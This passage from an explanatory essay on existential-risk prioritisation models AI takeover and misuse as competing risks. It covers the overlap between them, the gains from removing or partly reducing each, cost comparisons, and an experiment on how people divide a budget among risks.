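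Sienicki and Sienicki warn that two events can occur together without one contributing to the other, so investigators would need other evidence to show that one caused the other. If someone had tampered with a model's training data, developers could retrain the model without the altered data and see whether its dangerous behaviour disappeared. To judge whether misuse slows development, researchers could examine what governments and companies did after earlier incidents, and whether they had already planned it.

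Kasirzadeh suggests using computer simulations to study how AI failures might spread between institutions. A simulation can show whether a chain of failures is possible under stated assumptions and which links matter most. Modellers still have to estimate how strong the links are, for example from past power cuts, market crashes and cyberattacks. If they assume that each failure makes the next more likely, the simulation will produce a positive relation between the risks whether or not one exists in reality.

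## When the missing fraction changes a decision

Researchers may never find out how strongly takeover and misuse are related, but some decisions don't depend on the answer. Suppose a government can afford to eliminate one of the two risks in the 100 worlds. If it eliminates misuse, the total risk falls from 30% to the net risk of takeover, so the gain is

30% − (10% + q × 20%) = 20% × (1 − q).

If it eliminates takeover, the gain is 10% × (1 − q′), where q′ is the missing fraction for misuse.

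| Assumption | Gain from removing misuse | Gain from removing takeover | Ratio of the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each world is open to only one risk | 20 points | 10 points | 2.0 |
| Independence | 18.8 points | 8.8 points | 2.1 |
| 40 reckless worlds carry all the risk | 15.2 points | 5.9 points | 2.6 |
| q = 80%, q′ = 20% | 4 points | 8 points | 0.5 |

The gain from preventing a catastrophe is the number of worlds that only that catastrophe threatens. In the last row, 16 of the 20 worlds lost to misuse would have had a takeover anyway, so preventing misuse saves only four. Preventing takeover saves eight, even though misuse comes first twice as often as takeover does.

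Strong dependence alone does not reverse the order. With a Clayton copula and a Kendall's tau of 0.9, the gains are 4.4 points for misuse and 1.6 for takeover, because the overlap reduces both. Removing takeover gains more only if q is greater than (1 + q′)/2, so q must be above 50%. The last row would make sense if the misuse-first worlds were careless about everything, while most takeover-first worlds had kept their AI systems well away from criminals but failed to notice that one was misaligned. This is possible, but a forecaster would need some reason to believe it.

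These gains assume that removing one risk does not change the other's latent time. Restricting access without outside inspectors, which raised takeover risk to 33% in the earlier example, would increase total risk by three points.

### A 90% risk followed by another

Cumulative incidence can be a poor guide to priorities when one danger comes before another. Suppose there is a 90% chance of a biological catastrophe before 2030 and, if humanity survives to 2030, a 90% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. The cumulative incidences are 90% for biology and 9% for AI, and the total risk is 99%. Someone who divided a budget in these proportions would spend ten times as much on biology as on AI.

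If the two risks are independent, removing either one leaves a 90% risk from the other, so each gain is 9 points. AI looks like the smaller danger only because few worlds survive long enough to face it.

Removing the AI risk gains 9 points however the two risks are related, because the biological danger is over before the AI danger begins. The gain from removing the biological risk depends on q. It ranges from zero, if all the worlds lost to biology would later have had an AI catastrophe, to 90 points, if none would. If the risks are independent, q is 90%, the same as the AI risk among the survivors, and the gain is 9 points. If the worlds lost to biology would also have been worse at managing AI, q is higher and the gain is below 9 points.

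Removing either risk alone raises the chance of survival from 1% to only 10%, because most of the worlds saved from one catastrophe are lost to the other. Removing both would raise it to 100%. *High risk, low reward*, a philosophy paper, argues that across a range of assumptions, a high level of existential risk makes reducing that risk much less valuable.

### Starting from net risks

According to *A critique of The Precipice*, Ord argues in the book that when risks are highly correlated, the most probable ones contribute disproportionately to the total. The critics' working notes, *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, add that he expects some positive correlation between most pairs of risks. The notes also suggest checking any set of priorities by assuming that the risks are independent, then fully correlated, then fully anti-correlated, and seeing what changes.

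We can try this check on the earlier forecaster who started from net risks of 15% for takeover and 22% for misuse.

| Relation between the risks | Total risk | Gain from removing misuse | Gain from removing takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correlated | 22% | 7 points | 0 points |
| Independent | 33.7% | 18.7 points | 11.7 points |
| Fully anti-correlated | 37% | 22 points | 15 points |

Removing misuse always gains 7 points more, which is the difference between the two net risks. A forecaster who is confident of both net risks can therefore tell which risk is better to remove without knowing how much they overlap.

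### How people divide a budget

Most real budgets pay for partial reductions in several risks. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) tested how well people divide money among risks. Participants in an online experiment played the director of an organisation with $100 million to spend on minimising the chance that any of three independent disasters happened. They saw how likely each disaster was and how far that probability would fall if they spent the whole budget on it. Smaller sums bought proportionally smaller reductions.

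Let sᵢ be the chance of surviving disaster i with no spending, aᵢ the increase that the whole budget would buy, and vᵢ the share of the budget that goes to it. The chance of surviving all three is the product of the terms sᵢ + aᵢvᵢ. An extra dollar raises this product in proportion to

aᵢ / (sᵢ + aᵢvᵢ).

The best plan is therefore to spend first on the disaster where this ratio is highest, and to keep spending until the ratio is equal for every disaster that receives money. This favours disasters where money can help a lot and those that humanity is least likely to survive. For example, if the chances of surviving two disasters are 4% and 40%, raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because the overall chance of survival becomes 3.6% rather than 3.2%.

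In November 2023, 783 people passed the study's check question and completed the first experiment, each solving six of 120 problems. On average, they divided the money more evenly than the best plan would. They correctly gave more to disasters where money achieved more, but gave too little to those with the lowest chance of survival. Elga and colleagues considered whether people had tried to maximise the sum of the three survival chances instead of the product. But participants didn't spend everything on the disaster where money achieved most, as they should have if that had been their goal.

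A second experiment, in January 2024, tested two presentations meant to make the problem easier. One group of 797 people saw the effect of spending as an increase in the chance of avoiding each disaster. Another group of 492 also saw the factor by which the whole budget would multiply that chance. Neither presentation improved the allocations. The multiplying factor seems to have confused people, since 59% of those who saw it failed the check question, compared with about a third in the other groups.

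The results are good evidence that the multiplicative structure is unintuitive, at least to the American adults who took part. Elga and colleagues say that other researchers should repeat the study with policymakers, and that real spending usually has diminishing returns. An even split is also sometimes almost as good as the best plan. Suppose the chances of surviving two disasters are 50% and 60%, and the whole budget would add 20 percentage points to either. The best plan spends 75% of the money on the first disaster and gives a 42.25% chance of surviving both, compared with 42% for an even split.

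The participants knew that the disasters were independent, so the experiments can't show how people would deal with a missing fraction. The remedy that Elga and colleagues suggest is to show decision-makers complete spending plans, each labelled with its effect on overall risk, instead of asking them to compare projects one by one. This would also help when risks are dependent, because the label could account for worlds that a project saves from one catastrophe but that are then lost to another.

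### When small risks make the correction negligible

One of the study's example problems had disasters with probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, which leaves less than a 0.1% chance of surviving all three. When Elga posted the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter, Vasco, objected that the real chance of surviving near-term extinction risks is close to 100%. He argued that if each risk is at most 10%, the gain from small reductions is roughly their sum, and the interaction between risks hardly matters. A funder should then spend wherever money buys the largest reduction.

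Elga largely agreed. If the chances of surviving two risks are s₁ and s₂, raising s₁ by a small amount x increases the overall chance of survival by x × s₂, and raising s₂ by x increases it by x × s₁. With survival chances of 90% and 99%, reducing the larger risk is worth 10% more than reducing the smaller one by the same amount. With 80% and 99%, it is worth about 24% more. He added that Ord makes the same point in Appendix D of *The Precipice* and notes that the effect matters very little when all the risks are close to zero.

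For independent risks the objection is right, and it often holds even when one risk is fairly large. The critics of *The Precipice* give an example with a one in six risk of extinction from AI and a one in 100,000 risk from an asteroid. They compare the probabilities and conclude that eliminating the AI risk would be about 17,000 times as valuable. If the two risks are independent, the correct ratio is 20,000, because one in six of the worlds saved from an asteroid would be lost to AI anyway. No plausible decision would depend on the difference. Independence is a reasonable assumption here, since an asteroid's path has nothing to do with how people manage AI.

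If the risks are independent in the 100 worlds, a one-point reduction in the net risk of misuse is worth 13% more than the same reduction in the net risk of takeover. That difference could settle a close choice, but errors in the 10% and 20% estimates could easily matter more.

However, the missing fraction can be large even when the risks are small. Suppose that out of 1,000 worlds, takeover comes first in 10, misuse comes first in 20, and neither happens in 970. If the two latent times are independent and misuse's hazard is always twice takeover's, removing misuse would save 19.9 worlds from both catastrophes. Now suppose instead that all the danger is in 32 reckless worlds, and that the two times are independent within that group. Most of the worlds spared misuse would still face a high risk of takeover, so removing misuse would save only 10.7. The total risk is 3% in both cases, but the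 shared cause cuts the benefit of removing misuse almost in half.

Vasco's calculation multiplies the two survival probabilities, so it doesn't cover this case. A forecaster can ignore q when the risks are small and roughly independent, but not when most of both risks comes from the same few possible worlds, however small the total risk is.

### Partial reductions

Few policies eliminate a risk, and comparing policies as if they did can favour the wrong one. *What's the best way to allocate resources towards decreasing existential risk?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example with three independent risks whose survival chances are 80%, 90% and 90%. Eliminating one of the 10% risks gives an overall survival chance of 72%. Halving the 20% risk gives 72.9%, and is probably easier than eliminating a risk.

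When risks are dependent, the value of partly reducing one also depends on which worlds avoid that catastrophe. If a policy prevents a quarter of the misuse catastrophes and is equally likely to work in any of the 20 worlds, the gain is a quarter of 20 × (1 − q) points, or one point if q is 80%.

But some attacks are easier to stop than others. With q at 80%, four of the 20 misuse-first worlds would have had no takeover by the date if misuse had been stopped. Stopping misuse in just those four would gain four points, as much as stopping it everywhere, while stopping it in four of the other 16 would gain nothing by the date. The useful number for a partial policy is therefore the missing fraction among the worlds where that policy would work, which may differ from the average q. For example, if amateurs mostly succeed where safety rules are weak, a filter that stops only amateurs may prevent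 misuse in worlds that are unusually prone to takeover.

### Adding the costs

The relative cost of removing each risk can matter more than q. Under independence, removing misuse gains 2.1 times as much as removing takeover, so it is better value if it costs less than 2.1 times as much. In the example with 40 reckless worlds, the limit is 2.6 times. If removing misuse cost five times as much, removing takeover would be better value under either assumption. With q at 80% and q′ at 20%, removing misuse would be better value only if it cost less than half as much as removing takeover.

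Ord suggested that when nobody knows which risk is easier to reduce, the world should divide its resources in proportion to each risk's contribution to the total. His critics traced this rule to an article by Owen Cotton-Barratt, who stated it only as a conjecture. They also doubted that such ignorance was the right starting assumption, since scientists understand biological risks better than misaligned AI and may find them easier to reduce. The rule also needs a definition of "contribution". With q at 80% and q′ at 20%, takeover would receive a third of the resources if contribution meant cumulative incidence, but two-thirds if it meant the gain from removal.

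According to the critics, Ord suggests in a footnote that a given amount of effort may change the odds of a catastrophe by a fixed factor. Halving the odds, for example, would take a 50% risk down to 33%, a 20% risk to 11% and a 10% risk to 5%. The same effort would then cut a risk by the most percentage points when it is near 50%. This is only a rule of thumb, and a specific estimate of a policy's cost and effect is more useful if anyone can make one.

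Reducing a risk can mean giving up benefits as well as spending money. The EA Forum's reference entry *Total existential risk* explains that comparing risks by their contribution to the total assumes that all existential catastrophes are about equally bad. It adds that AI may complicate this comparison because the technology that creates the risk could also help humanity fulfil its potential. In the earlier example, halting AI development cut the total risk from 30% to 2%, but people in the 70 worlds that were already safe would lose whatever benefits AI would have brought.

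Once the government knows the costs, it can check whether q affects its decision before paying anyone to study it. Suppose a programme to eliminate misuse is worth its price if it lowers total risk by at least 10 points, which it does if q is below 50%. Ana, whose average q is 10%, expects it to lower risk by 18 points and would fund it. Ben, whose average is 60%, expects only 8 points and would not. If a cheaper programme had to lower risk by only 5 points, both would fund it and would not need to resolve their disagreement about q.

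A high missing fraction also strengthens the case for measures that reduce both risks. With q at 80% and q′ at 20%, 18 of the 30 worlds that suffer a catastrophe would have suffered the other one too. Removing only one risk saves none of those 18. A measure that made a third of the 30 worlds safe from both catastrophes would gain 10 points, more than eliminating either risk alone would.
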